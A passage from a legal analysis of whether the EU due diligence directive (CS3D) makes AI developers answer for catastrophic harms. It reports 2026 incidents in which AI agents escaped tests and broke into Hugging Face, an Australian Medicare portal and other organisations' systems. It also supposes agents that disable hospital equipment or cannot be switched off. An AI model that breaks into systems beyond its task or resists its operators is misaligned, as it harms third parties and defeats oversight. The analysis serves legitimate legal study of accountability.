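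| Adequate standard of living (ICESCR 11) | Loss of water, food or heating after an attack on infrastructure | Yes | Disputed if a criminal intervenes | Yes, on the same evidence |
| Freedom of expression (ICCPR 19) | Shutdown of communications; automated censorship | Yes | Yes for a shutdown, doubtful for false information | Usually |
| Political participation (ICCPR 25) | Tampering with votes; seizure of power with the help of AI | Doubtful, because states run elections | Yes for altered votes, doubtful for persuasion | Depends on what the model can do |
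| Self-determination (ICCPR 1) | Permanent loss of a people's power to govern itself | Very doubtful | Unclear | A developer would call it speculative |

The right to health is the best candidate among the unlisted rights. It would cover people who survive an engineered disease with lasting damage, whom the right to life protects less clearly. A company can plainly harm people's health by its own conduct, for example when its factory poisons people living nearby. The main uncertainty is whether the impairment still counts as direct when it results from an attacker's crime.

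The right to an adequate standard of living has the same problem. It includes food, clothing and housing, so it is relevant to an attack that leaves a city without essential supplies. According to Amnesty International, Parliament wanted to list it as a separate right, but neither the Commission nor the Council had done so. The final list protects workers' access to food and water in the workplace and children's standard of living, so other adults have to rely on the clause for unlisted rights.

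The entry on children may make the clause less important in practice. An epidemic or a long power cut would harm children as well as adults, and point 8 lists children's rights to health and to an adequate standard of living without the extra conditions. If releasing the model would be an abuse of those rights, the developer must take preventive measures regardless of the clause, and those measures would also protect adults. The clause would still matter when an authority assessed the severity of the impact or decided who was owed a remedy.

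Freedom of expression includes the freedom to receive information. A company can abuse this right by cutting off its customers' communications, and an AI system that disabled a country's networks would have much the same effect. A flood of convincing falsehoods is harder to fit under this right, because people can still say and read what they like, even if it is difficult to find out what is true.

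The two political rights are the closest match for a different kind of catastrophe, in which few people die but a small group, or an AI system that nobody can stop, takes control of a country. Article 25 of the ICCPR protects the right to vote in genuine elections. Someone who uses a model to alter the count directly harms the voters' interest, but if the model is used to persuade voters, they still make their own choice. On FIDH's broad view, a developer can contribute to a state's failure to hold a genuine election. A court that took a narrower view might accept this only if the company helped run the election, for instance by supplying the software.

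Self-determination describes the loss most exactly, since it is the right of peoples to determine their political status freely. Point 16 of the annex already draws on the article that contains this right, but only to protect land, resources and means of subsistence. The political part of the right belongs to peoples, and the UN Human Rights Committee does not hear individual complaints about it, but the directive requires "an impact on persons". An authority could reply that a people consists of persons, but it would be asking a court to apply a rule against colonial and foreign domination to a software company, and would probably lose.

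### The missing right to property

The gap is larger for economic damage. Neither the ICCPR nor the ICESCR contains a right to property, because the states that drafted them could not agree on one. Article 17 of the Universal Declaration protects property, and the Commission's 2022 proposal listed the Declaration, so an authority could have applied that right through the clause for unlisted rights. The negotiators removed the Declaration from the list, and the clause covers only rights in the instruments that remain. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights also protect property, but the annex lists neither.

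The annex does mention "lawfully acquired possessions", in point 15(d). It protects them only against measurable environmental degradation, such as polluted soil or water, so it would not help the victims of a cyberattack. The comparison by Rothenburg and colleagues shows that the original entry was wider and referred to the normal use of property and the normal conduct of economic activity, but it also depended on environmental degradation. Point 16 protects people against unlawful eviction and the loss of land that secures their livelihood, so it would not cover the loss of a bank balance either.

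Cuatrecasas' *Legal interests protected by the CS3D* (2024), a commentary by a Spanish law firm, argues that companies should look beyond the lists' literal wording. It relies on the preamble, which describes human rights as indivisible and refers to standards that the annex does not include. FIDH adds that omitting a treaty does not remove all the rights in it, because the two covenants protect many of the same rights in more general terms. Both arguments can support a broad reading of a right in a listed treaty, but they cannot add a right to property, because the residual clause covers only rights in a listed treaty.

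FIDH also urged governments to add missing treaties, or drop the conditions, in their national laws. Omnibus I has since replaced Article 4, which governs how far national laws may depart from the directive, so this advice may no longer hold.

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a payment network and destroys the records of several million accounts. Customers who can no longer buy food or pay their rent might rely on the right to an adequate standard of living. Customers who lose their savings but can still live decently have no obvious right to invoke. Businesses that lose money have no obvious right either, since the covenants protect human beings. The directive might therefore require a developer to prevent an attack that cuts off one town's water, but not one that costs people across Europe billions of euros while leaving them fed and housed.

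An authority would probably do best to rely on point 4 of the annex, which covers privacy and correspondence. If the agent read private messages or account details, the intrusion could be an adverse impact even though the financial loss was not, and a developer that prevented the intrusion would usually also prevent the loss. But the measures a company must take depend on the severity of the adverse impact. If only the invasion of privacy counts, a developer could defend precautions that were adequate for a leak of personal data but far too weak for an attack on the payment system.

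## Do the acts of an AI system outside its developer's control count?

In the example of the payment network, nobody told the AI agent to break in. The customers' right to privacy matters under the directive only if the break-in was an abuse of that right arising from the developer's operations. The developer could object that it abused no right, because it never wanted its system to break in. Developers could raise this objection after any loss of control, because there may be no person who decided to do harm.

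No article of the directive specifies whose act it is when software does something nobody instructed it to do. The closest guidance is the annex's example of the security guards.

### The guards in the annex

In the European Union's current text, point 1, on the right to life, and point 2, on torture and cruel treatment, both cover harm by guards "due to a lack of instruction or control by the company". The company is responsible because it put the guards to work and then failed to direct or restrain them, even if it had forbidden the violence.

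A developer is in a similar position when it gives a task to an AI agent, a system that works through many steps with little supervision. The developer instructs the agent through its training and the task itself. It controls the agent by limiting which computers it can reach, watching what it does and keeping the ability to stop it. Since the example mentions instruction "or" control, a company that gives good instructions but cannot enforce them is not excused.

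The distinction matters most in safety tests. To find out how dangerous a model could be, a developer may switch off some of the public version's safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". A developer that relaxes a model's instructions in this way relies on control alone, so a failure of control is harder to excuse.

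A second argument is that Article 8 covers only a company's own operations and those of its subsidiaries and business partners, and an AI system is neither a subsidiary nor a business partner. So if a developer runs an agent on its own computers for its own purposes, the agent's acts are either part of the developer's own operations or not part of anyone's operations.

A Canadian tribunal faced a version of this choice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after their trip. Air Canada denied liability, and the tribunal took it to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay compensation. The case was a small claim about wrong information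 and does not bind European courts, but they would probably be just as reluctant to let a company blame its own software.

### Where the comparison is weak

A guard has his own legal duties, so when he kills someone, he commits a wrong for which the company can share responsibility. An AI system has no legal duties and cannot violate anyone's rights, so a developer could argue that the example does not apply because the system commits no wrong for which the developer could share responsibility.

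Even if an AI system is only a machine, its developer could still be responsible, because nobody else's decision comes between the developer and the harm. The case resembles a factory whose faulty boiler kills the neighbours, where it doesn't matter that the boiler has no duties. But a machine can't do wrong as a guard can, so an authority would have to find the wrong in the developer's own conduct. Some accidents are nobody's fault, and it would be odd to call those human rights abuses.

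The difference in tasks between the guards and the AI agents would be a weak defence for the developer, because the example of the guards is expressly not exhaustive. The guards protect the company's property and staff, while the agents in the 2026 incidents were doing research or being tested. But the guards' task probably matters only because it shows that they work for the company, and an agent being tested also works for its developer.

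It is harder to decide whether a developer should answer for an agent that abandons its task. A company might not answer for a guard who robs a bank on his day off, and a developer could argue that its agent had similarly acted outside its job. OpenAI's statements about Hugging Face could support either the view that its models were pursuing their task or the view that they had abandoned it. Fortune (2026) reports the company's early explanation that the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", as they were looking for the answers to a test. In August, however, OpenAI wrote that their actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. Both accounts can be true if the models were pursuing a good score and ignored the purpose of the test. In any case, unlike an off-duty guard, an agent runs on the developer's computers, at the developer's expense, until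 someone stops it. An agent that abandons its task also shows a lack of control more clearly than one that pursues it too eagerly.

Finally, the example appears only in points 1 and 2, not in point 4, on privacy. A developer could infer that lawmakers wanted companies to answer for uncontrolled guards only when someone dies or suffers cruel treatment. But the definition of an adverse human rights impact uses the same word, "abuse", for every listed right, so it would be strange if failing to control one's agents counted as an abuse when they kill people but not when they read people's letters.

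### Fault and foresight

The words "due to a lack of instruction or control" suggest that the company must have failed in some way. They would have no purpose in the comparison if everything an AI system did automatically counted as an abuse by its developer. A developer whose agent defeated precautions that any competent expert would have approved has therefore probably not abused a right.

Whether abuse requires fault makes little difference to the duty to prevent harm, since the directive never requires more than appropriate measures. It matters once the harm has happened, because a company must remedy only adverse impacts that it caused, alone or jointly. If abuse requires fault, a careful developer owes the victims no remedy under the directive; otherwise, it might have to pay even though it took every measure the directive required.

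The guard example does not require intention. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports OpenAI's position that a breach of an Australian government website by one of its agents, in June 2026, was unintentional. Lack of intent would not be a defence, because a company whose guards kill for lack of control did not intend the killing either. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to Australian members of parliament for the breach. An apology is not a legal admission, but it would fit poorly with a claim that the agent's acts were not the company's.

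The Australian government has moved towards a fault standard of its own. In November 2026 it accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. They include a suggested "failure to prevent" offence, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A company would commit the offence if a model it was responsible for developing engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This is close to the annex's example, with a model in place of the guard.

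Nobody has tested whether existing Australian law treats an agent's acts as the company's, though a developer could argue that Australia would not need a new offence if it did. The Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. Criminal law also usually requires a guilty mind, whereas a supervisory authority under the directive would enforce a duty to take precautions. The Australian proposal also leaves the most difficult part open, because the government has yet to define how much a company must have known, or how negligent it must have been (Edison, *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*).

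In its legal analysis, BIICL assumes that a company has to consider what its AI system does to people's rights, but does not discuss a system that disobeys. Its comparison of the directive with the AI Act is still useful here, because Article 9 of that act requires a risk management system for high-risk AI, covering the foreseeable risks that the AI "can pose to health, safety or fundamental rights". The EU adopted both laws on 13 June 2024, so the lawmakers who wrote "abuse" into the directive were familiar with the idea that a system can endanger rights and that a company must manage the danger.

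The remaining issue is whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. It is foreseeable that an armed guard may shoot somebody, but a developer would argue that an AI agent's behaviour is far less predictable, and that a company cannot be at fault for failing to control something it had no reason to expect. This defence was more plausible before 2026. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. The company called the incident as much a failure of alignment (the models did not pursue what their developer intended) as a failure of security.

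Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI was writing "with the benefit of hindsight", and a court should allow for that, because warnings are easier to recognise once somebody has collected them. But companies must address adverse impacts they should have identified as well as those they did identify, and these warnings were in OpenAI's own records.

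The Australian incident is a better test of that standard. The agent got into the website about three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's security team did not document the intrusion until August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The team found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It would be harsh to expect anyone to spot one run among billions by reading the records, but more reasonable to expect a company that operates agents on this scale to have an alarm for one that enters a government's computers.

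Any large developer will find it very difficult to call such behaviour unforeseeable by the time the directive's duties apply, in July 2029. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, adds that Google's Gemini reached the systems of three companies during a test in May 2026.

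### Whose rights did the agents affect in 2026?

Even if the directive had applied in 2026 and covered these developers, attributing the agents' acts to them would not have been enough to establish an adverse human rights impact, because somebody's right must also have been affected. For a break-in, the obvious candidate is point 4 of the annex, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with a person's privacy, family, home or correspondence and refers to Article 17 of the ICCPR for its meaning.

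The UN Human Rights Committee's general comment on that article, No. 16 of 1988, requires states to protect privacy against companies as well as officials. The committee considers an interference unlawful if no law provides for it, so an authority would not have to prove that the developer had committed a crime. The committee also wants the law to regulate the gathering and holding of personal information on computers. This weakens a defence the developer might try, that no human looked at the files, because the developer may be holding them if the agent copied them.

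A company whose trade secrets leak cannot rely on Article 17 of the ICCPR, and neither can a government department whose files leak. The ICCPR obliges states to secure its rights to "all individuals", and the rights to family and home make little sense for a corporation. But a company's servers may hold its employees' messages or its customers' addresses, and these people have a right to privacy no matter who owns the server.

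**The Medicare portal.** On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching public medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The government later tabled in parliament an email about the incident from OpenAI to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. In it, OpenAI said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files, but that OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

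Edison lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved, which contradicts the email. OpenAI has an interest in its own version, but Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, has supported the part that matters most for privacy. He said that the portal held only aggregate statistics on the use of medical services, and no personal medical data or bank details, according to bzh.life. On this evidence, the breach affected a government's security but nobody's privacy. An authority applying the directive would probably have found no actual adverse impact, even though Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes the breach as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

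The same agent may, however, have created a potential adverse impact. Earlier that morning it had tried and failed to obtain non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If those data concerned identifiable patients, only the institute's defences stopped the agent from interfering with their privacy. OpenAI would then have had to take measures to prevent another attempt, and the failed attempt would have been a stronger reason to do so than the successful one.

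The incident also shows a weakness in the directive's complaints procedure, because people cannot complain about a breach they have not heard of. OpenAI notified Services Australia almost twelve weeks after the breach. The Standard reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

Hugging Face's first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. The company was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. According to Axios, OpenAI's later technical report confirms that the agents reached credentials and some internal data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), a secondary account on a personal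 blog, adds that the agents reached five customer datasets, which appeared to be related to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

Test questions rarely contain private information, so if Dubach is right about the datasets, Hugging Face and its customers suffered a commercial injury that point 4 does not cover. Point 4 would apply if a dataset had contained people's medical notes or conversations, and the right would belong to the people described in the data. The credentials are a borderline case. A password for a machine reveals nothing about a person, but if it opens a database of personal information, its exposure creates a privacy risk that the developer would have to assess.

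On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). There was an adverse impact if the models reached payroll records or staff emails at even one of the three, because that would interfere with the employees' privacy. If they reached only source code or technical settings, they affected no right in the directive's annex. Under the directive, a developer that had repaired the faulty test would still have to find out whose information its models had obtained, to know whether it owed anyone a remedy.

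In all these cases the agents entered computers they had no permission to enter. If the directive had applied, its treatment of these intrusions would have depended largely on chance, since an agent looking for test answers or spending figures does not choose its targets according to whether they hold personal data. For prevention, it would be sensible to treat any uncontrolled intrusion as a potential interference with privacy, because the developer cannot know beforehand what its agent will find. A developer could object, with some justification, that this stretches a right to privacy into a general rule on computer security. But the developer would owe preventive measures only because personal data are so common on networked computers that an agent able to break into them will eventually reach some.

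### When the system causes deaths

Suppose an agent escapes from a test in the same way and enters a hospital's network. While trying to finish its task, it disables life-support equipment, and forty patients die.

An authority would use Article 3(1)(c)(i), the part of the definition that covers listed rights, together with point 1 of the annex. Its case would be stronger than in the biological example. The developer was running the agent itself, so it could not blame an attacker or argue that lawmakers had excluded harm from customers' use of a product. The guard example applies almost directly, since people died because the company did not control something acting on its behalf. General Comment 36 also supports this result because it extends the right to life to foreseeable and preventable deaths.

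The dispute would be about whether the developer should have foreseen the deaths. The developer would say that it knew its agents might enter other people's computers but had no reason to expect anyone to die. An authority could reply that some computers keep people alive, and that a developer unable to control which computers its agents enter should expect them to reach one of these eventually, even if it could not predict which one.

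This reasoning is weaker for the catastrophic case, in which an AI system kills very large numbers of people to achieve an aim of its own. The incidents of 2026 are evidence of agents that ignore limits, but not of agents that want to hurt anyone. Fortune quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the break-in, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Deaths on that scale would clearly fall under point 1. The directive's rules on severity and likelihood determine how seriously a company must take such an unlikely harm.

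Survivors would also be in a stronger position than survivors of a deliberate attack. An authority would still need the residual clause for injured adults, but the developer could no longer argue that a criminal had directly impaired their health, because its own AI agent disabled the hospital's equipment.

If a customer was running the agent, responsibility would be more divided. The customer may have given it dangerous instructions or unnecessary access, while the developer may have supplied a system that ignores instructions. If the customer is a business with a contract, the two could have caused the deaths jointly. If the agent copied itself to computers that neither of them controls, the developer might claim that its operations had ended. An authority would answer that control failed while the developer was still running the agent, so the deaths arose from the developer's operations.

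### When nobody dies

People could also lose control of an AI system without anyone dying. Suppose a system that runs a country's tax, payment and communications networks stops responding to its operators' commands. Nobody is willing to switch it off because that would stop everyone's wages. Public services keep running, but ministers and voters can't change the system's decisions.

The right to life would not apply, but an authority could look for another listed right that the system infringed to stay in charge. If the system read private messages, point 4 would cover the interference. If it threatened people or had them detained, point 3, on liberty and security, would apply. If it prevented workers from organising a strike, point 13 would apply. In each case the developer would have to prevent that particular infringement, but a system that kept its power without doing any of these things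 would fall outside all three points.

To address the loss of power itself, an authority would have to rely on the residual clause and the rights to political participation or self-determination, and it is doubtful whether a company can abuse those rights. The authority would also have to show an "impact on persons". Citizens whose votes no longer change anything have suffered such an impact, but a developer would argue that the vote still takes place and that the state is responsible for the votes' loss of effect because it chose to rely on the system.

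The developer's argument is strongest if the state gave up control gradually. A ministry that lets an AI system decide tax cases, and can take those decisions back, has lost nothing against its will. If it later dismisses the staff who knew how to do the work, it may no longer be able to take the decisions back, even though the system has always followed its instructions. The guard example does not help here, because it depends on a failure to instruct or control, and for most of that time everyone involved would have said that the system was under control.

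## Could the environmental entries reach an engineered pathogen?

An engineered pathogen might spread to livestock and wild animals as well as people, or an attacker might put it in a city's drinking water. An authority that doubted its case under the right to life could therefore turn to the annex's environmental entries. It would have to match the attack to a specific entry, because the environmental half of the definition covers only what the annex lists.

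Under Article 3(1)(b) of the directive's current text, environmental harm must result from the breach of one of eighteen listed prohibitions and obligations: points 15 and 16 of Part I, Section 1, and the sixteen points of Part II. No catch-all clause covers environmental harm that arises in other ways.

The list has gaps because the drafters built Part II from existing treaties. In *Corporate Environmental Due Diligence and Reporting in the EU*, a legal analysis from the campaign groups ClientEarth and Frank Bold, Van Den Berghe, Mautray and colleagues (2024) call this approach "narrow and incomplete". States have made environmental treaties one problem at a time, and some problems, such as plastic pollution, had no binding treaty when lawmakers wrote the directive. Van Den Berghe and colleagues prefer the OECD's non-binding guidelines for multinational companies. Unlike the directive, the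 guidelines include a general phrase, which covers significant changes in "the environment or biota" that harm ecosystems or people. Biota means living things, so a new virus might well fit that definition.

Points 15 and 16 are also on the list of human rights. If a breach of point 15 injures people, an authority can treat it as an adverse human rights impact without having to show lasting damage to nature. But point 15 applies only where there is environmental degradation.

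### Pollution and contagion

Point 15 prohibits causing "measurable environmental degradation", or another impact on natural resources, that has at least one of five consequences. These include harming a person's health or safety, denying someone safe drinking water and substantially impairing the natural basis of food production. A biological attack would easily have one of these consequences, since harming one person's health is enough, but showing that the attack degrades the environment is harder.

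The requirement that degradation be "measurable" is fairly easy to meet. Van Den Berghe and colleagues take the word to mean any detectable change from earlier conditions, and laboratories can detect a virus in air or sewage. It is harder to show that a virus in the air is degradation at all. Point 15 gives examples such as harmful soil change, air and water pollution, and deforestation. The list is open, because "such as" introduces it, and the analysis by ClientEarth and Frank Bold includes biological pollution among the ways companies damage water sources. In each of the examples, however, someone damages a natural resource and people may suffer as a result. Treating the spread of a virus between people as air pollution would mean treating a cough as air pollution too, since the virus is in the air only briefly and leaves it unchanged.

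Whether point 15 applies therefore depends on how the attack works.

| Attack | Effect on the environment | Does point 15 fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen or poison in a reservoir | Polluted water | Yes |
| Spores that persist in the soil | Harmful soil change | Yes |
| Disease of crops or livestock | Damage to the basis of food production | Probably, if the damage is substantial |
| Disease that kills pollinating insects | Loss of a service that ecosystems provide | Probably, if the loss is substantial |
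| Virus that spreads only between people | Brief presence in the air | Probably not |

An authority might try to move the human virus up the table by relying on "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from nature. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large study sponsored by the UN, includes the regulation of disease among them, as Van Den Berghe and colleagues show. But this service is nature's capacity to keep diseases in check, for example when predators limit the number of animals that carry them. An engineered virus may kill many people without weakening that capacity. Under recital 32 of the European Union's 2024 preamble, authorities judging whether damage to these services is substantial should also consider the environment's earlier condition and how long-lasting, widespread and reversible the damage is. A human epidemic may spread across the world and still leave ecosystems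 much as they were.

In the poisoned reservoir case, point 15 has an advantage over the human rights entries because it protects a person's health without requiring direct impairment. Without point 15, adults who fall ill but survive would depend on the residual clause, which has that requirement.

The authority would still have to show that the developer was responsible for the pollution. Point 15 prohibits "causing" degradation, and the person who poisons the reservoir plainly causes it, while the developer puts nothing in the water. Unlike the entry on the right to life, point 15 contains no example of a company that fails to control someone else.

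Van Den Berghe and colleagues argue that an environmental impact falls within point 15 if the company "knew or ought to have known" of the risk to human rights, a standard they take from the European Court of Human Rights. A developer whose tests had revealed the danger would meet that standard. But knowing about a danger is different from causing it, and in their examples the company or one of its suppliers does the damage. They also argue that point 15 covers greenhouse gases because every tonne adds to the warming, even though no single company causes climate change. This helps an authority, because it means a company can be one cause among many. But each of those companies emits something itself, whereas the developer only helps someone else to pollute.

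As with the right to life, the authority would have to rely on recital 45 and prove that the model substantially helped the attacker, so point 15 does not make the developer's responsibility easier to establish.

Loss of control fits more easily under point 15. Suppose a developer's own AI agent gets into the control system of a sewage works and empties untreated waste into a river that supplies drinking water. The river is polluted, people lose their water, and there is no attacker to blame. If the developer failed to control its agent, the case differs little from a spill at a badly run factory.

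Running AI systems day to day fits point 15 even more easily, because that point lists "excessive water consumption". Van Den Berghe and colleagues give the example of a farming company that pumps so much from an aquifer that its neighbours' wells run dry. A data centre that drained an aquifer to cool its computers would be in much the same position. If the developer owned the data centre, the damage would arise from its own operations, and if it rented the computers, their owner would probably be a supplier in its chain of activities.

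Point 16 is of little use in any of these attacks. It protects against eviction and loss of land when someone acquires, develops or otherwise uses land, forests or waters. Van Den Berghe and colleagues read it broadly enough to include farmers whose fields a nearby waste plant has contaminated. That reading is hard to extend to herders whose animals die of an engineered disease, because the waste plant at least uses land, while an AI developer that releases a model does not use the herders' pasture in any ordinary sense.

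### Epidemics in the preamble

Recital 35 of the European Union's 2024 text endorses "One Health", an approach recognised by the World Health Organization that treats the health of people, animals, plants and ecosystems as closely linked. The lawmakers concluded that environmental due diligence should include avoiding "environmental degradation that results in adverse health effects such as epidemics".

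The obvious case is a company that clears a forest and causes an epidemic by bringing people into contact with wild animals that carry an unfamiliar disease. An engineered epidemic starts in a laboratory and may involve no earlier damage to the environment. The recital describes environmental degradation as the cause and the epidemic as the result. This wording counts against treating a dangerous new virus as itself a form of degradation, although an authority could argue for that reading because under One Health there is no sharp line between human health and the environment.

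Even a broader recital could not extend the list. Recitals give the reasons for an EU law, while its articles and annexes contain the binding rules. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that a preamble has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Judges use recitals to choose between meanings of an unclear provision, but they cannot use one to give a provision a meaning clearly contrary to its words.

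An authority could therefore use Recital 35 to interpret point 15, but not to replace it. If someone released an engineered virus among farm animals and it later infected people, a developer might argue that point 15 is about local pollution and that a worldwide epidemic is too remote from the damage to the herds. The recital would be a good answer, since it shows that the lawmakers had epidemics in mind. It would be much less useful if the virus never infected animals, because the authority would still have no degradation to cite.

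The same recital refers to the right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, which the UN General Assembly recognised in July 2022 by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The annex does not list it as a separate right, and the residual clause does not cover it because a General Assembly resolution is not a listed instrument. Van Den Berghe and colleagues want member states to include this right in point 15 when they pass their national laws.

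An authority might also invoke the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before the scientific evidence is complete. Under recital 32, the environmental entries should follow the general principles of EU environmental law, and Van Den Berghe and colleagues include precaution among these. Precaution would help if scientists disagreed about whether a pathogen could spread to wildlife, but it would not help decide whether a purely human disease counts as environmental degradation, because that depends on what the words mean, not on scientific evidence.

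### Engineered viruses and the Cartagena Protocol

Part II, point 1 is the only entry in the annex that mentions engineered organisms. It obliges companies to avoid or minimise adverse impacts on biological diversity. It defines this duty by reference to the Convention on Biological Diversity, the law of the relevant country, and the Cartagena Protocol's obligations on living modified organisms.

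The Protocol is a 2000 treaty that mainly regulates the movement of modified organisms between countries. An exporter of modified seeds, for example, may need the importing country's agreement before the first shipment. But Article 2(2) is broader and requires states to ensure that the "development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release" of modified organisms prevent or reduce risks to biological diversity, "taking also into account risks to human health". The directive repeats this list of six activities.

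The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) defines a living organism as any biological entity that can transfer or replicate genetic material, including viruses. To be covered, the organism must also have "a novel combination of genetic material" obtained through modern biotechnology. A virus that an attacker has genetically altered would qualify, but a natural pathogen grown from a stolen sample would not. A laboratory copy of a known virus probably would not either, since the method is modern but the combination of genes is not new. Poisons such as ricin fall outside the definition because they are not alive. The treaty was written to protect biodiversity, and these distinctions have little to do with how many people a weapon could kill.

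The Protocol's exclusions would not help an attacker or a developer much. One covers the movement between countries of medicines for humans, where other international agreements or organisations deal with them. Organisms shipped for "contained use", or only passing through a country, are exempt from the procedure for obtaining the importing country's agreement. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* defines contained use as work inside a facility with measures that effectively limit contact with the outside environment. Organisms in both groups are still subject to the general duty in Article 2(2).

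The reference to biological diversity is a more serious limit. The Protocol applies to organisms that may harm the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity, and the words "taking also into account" make human health an additional consideration rather than a separate ground for applying the treaty. Biodiversity is the variety of living things and ecosystems, so a virus that infects only humans could kill millions of people without reducing it. A modified bird flu that also killed wild birds could reduce it. An authority might then have a better case under point 1, based on the harm to birds rather than to people.

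Another question is who has breached the obligation. The Protocol binds states, but this alone does not defeat the argument. Van Den Berghe and colleagues explain that the treaties in Part II identify the harms companies must look for, without binding companies directly. Someone who makes and releases a modified virus carries out several of the six activities, but an AI developer normally carries out none, because it has no organism to handle or release.

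The word "development" gives the authority its best argument. If a model designs the genome of a new virus, the model's developer could be said to take part in developing the organism. But the Protocol's definitions make this argument difficult, because a sequence on a computer cannot replicate and is not yet a living organism. The guide to the Convention that Van Den Berghe and colleagues cite doesn't help the authority either, since its examples of using biological resources are activities such as fishing, logging and draining wetlands, which are very different from answering a customer's questions.

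Point 1 would apply more naturally to a developer that pays for laboratory work. Suppose it hires a laboratory to check whether its model's designs produce working viruses, and an altered virus escapes and infects wildlife. The laboratory handled the organism, and it would probably be in the developer's chain of activities as a partner in developing the model. The developer would then have to consider the laboratory's biosafety, just as a clothing company has to consider conditions at a supplier's factory.

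None of the other entries in Part II refers to the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans biological weapons, but point 14, on wetlands, might unexpectedly cover the poisoning of a reservoir. The wetlands treaty it relies on includes artificial bodies of fresh water, so a reservoir could count as a wetland. An authority would then not have to show that anyone drank the poisoned water, but the developer's part in the poisoning would be as hard to prove as under point 15.

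### National laws linked to the treaties

Under Article 3(1)(b), the listed prohibitions and obligations apply "taking into account national legislation linked to" the treaties. Environmental treaties mostly instruct governments, and national laws turn those instructions into rules a company can follow. For example, a national biosafety law might require a permit before anyone releases a modified organism.

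A developer could argue that it has breached nothing unless it has broken such a law. Few biosafety laws would do much to regulate a company that supplies information and never handles an organism, so this defence would often succeed. Van Den Berghe and colleagues reject the interpretation it relies on, arguing that national law gives guidance on how companies should behave and that a company that waited for a breach of national law could not prevent potential impacts. The annex's wording supports them. Several entries prohibit only "unlawful" conduct, such as the unlawful treatment of mercury waste, and the word would be unnecessary if every environmental entry already required a breach of national law.

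Their argument is strongest for point 15, which describes the forbidden conduct itself and does not use the word "unlawful". It is weaker for the duty to protect biodiversity in Part II, point 1, which is so general that a company could hardly know what it required without more detailed rules. That entry also refers to "applicable law in the relevant jurisdiction", but Article 3 does not define the relevant jurisdiction. For a virus that a model helped to design, it might be the country where the developer is based, where the attacker built the virus or where the wildlife died. If one of those countries had a biosafety law that covered software for designing organisms, an authority would have a firmer basis for applying point 1 to the developer.

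## Do harms to future generations count?

If an engineered pathogen killed everyone on Earth, about eight billion people would die, and all the people who would have lived after them would never be born. Many writers on catastrophic risk think the second loss is far greater, because humanity might otherwise have lasted for a very long time.

The deaths of living people are enough for an authority to act under the directive against a developer whose model helped to make the pathogen, because they fall under the right to life in point 1 of the annex. The claim that the loss of later generations also counts is much weaker. The directive's current text defines an adverse human rights impact as "an impact on persons", and nothing can have an impact on somebody who never exists.

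### People who will be born and people who never will

"Future generations" usually means people who will be born later, and the directive can protect them. If a developer publishes a model in 2030 and an attacker uses it to kill thousands of people in 2045, the victims could include ten-year-olds who did not exist when the developer acted. Those children are persons when they die, and the definition does not require victims to be alive when the company makes its decision. A company that buries toxic waste would likewise harm a person if the waste poisoned a child born five years later.

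People who are never born because humanity has died out, by contrast, never hold any rights. Suppose a pathogen makes everyone on Earth infertile but kills nobody and does no other damage. Humanity would end within about a century, yet point 1 would not apply. An authority could still act for the people alive today, because Article 12 of the ICESCR protects their health and Article 23 of the ICCPR protects their right to found a family. It would mostly have to use the residual clause. But it would be treating the end of humanity as a mass injury to the living, and would not count the centuries without people that followed.

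The environmental half of the definition does not mention persons, and some of the treaties it relies on refer to future generations. The Convention on Biological Diversity defines sustainable use by the needs of present and future generations, and the World Heritage Convention obliges states to pass natural sites on to later generations. However, these treaties protect only nature and heritage, and biodiversity might well increase if there were no people.

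### Future generations in the listed treaties

Courts and UN bodies have considered future generations mainly in climate cases. Decisions under the treaties listed in the directive's annex matter most, because the directive uses those treaties to define the rights it lists.

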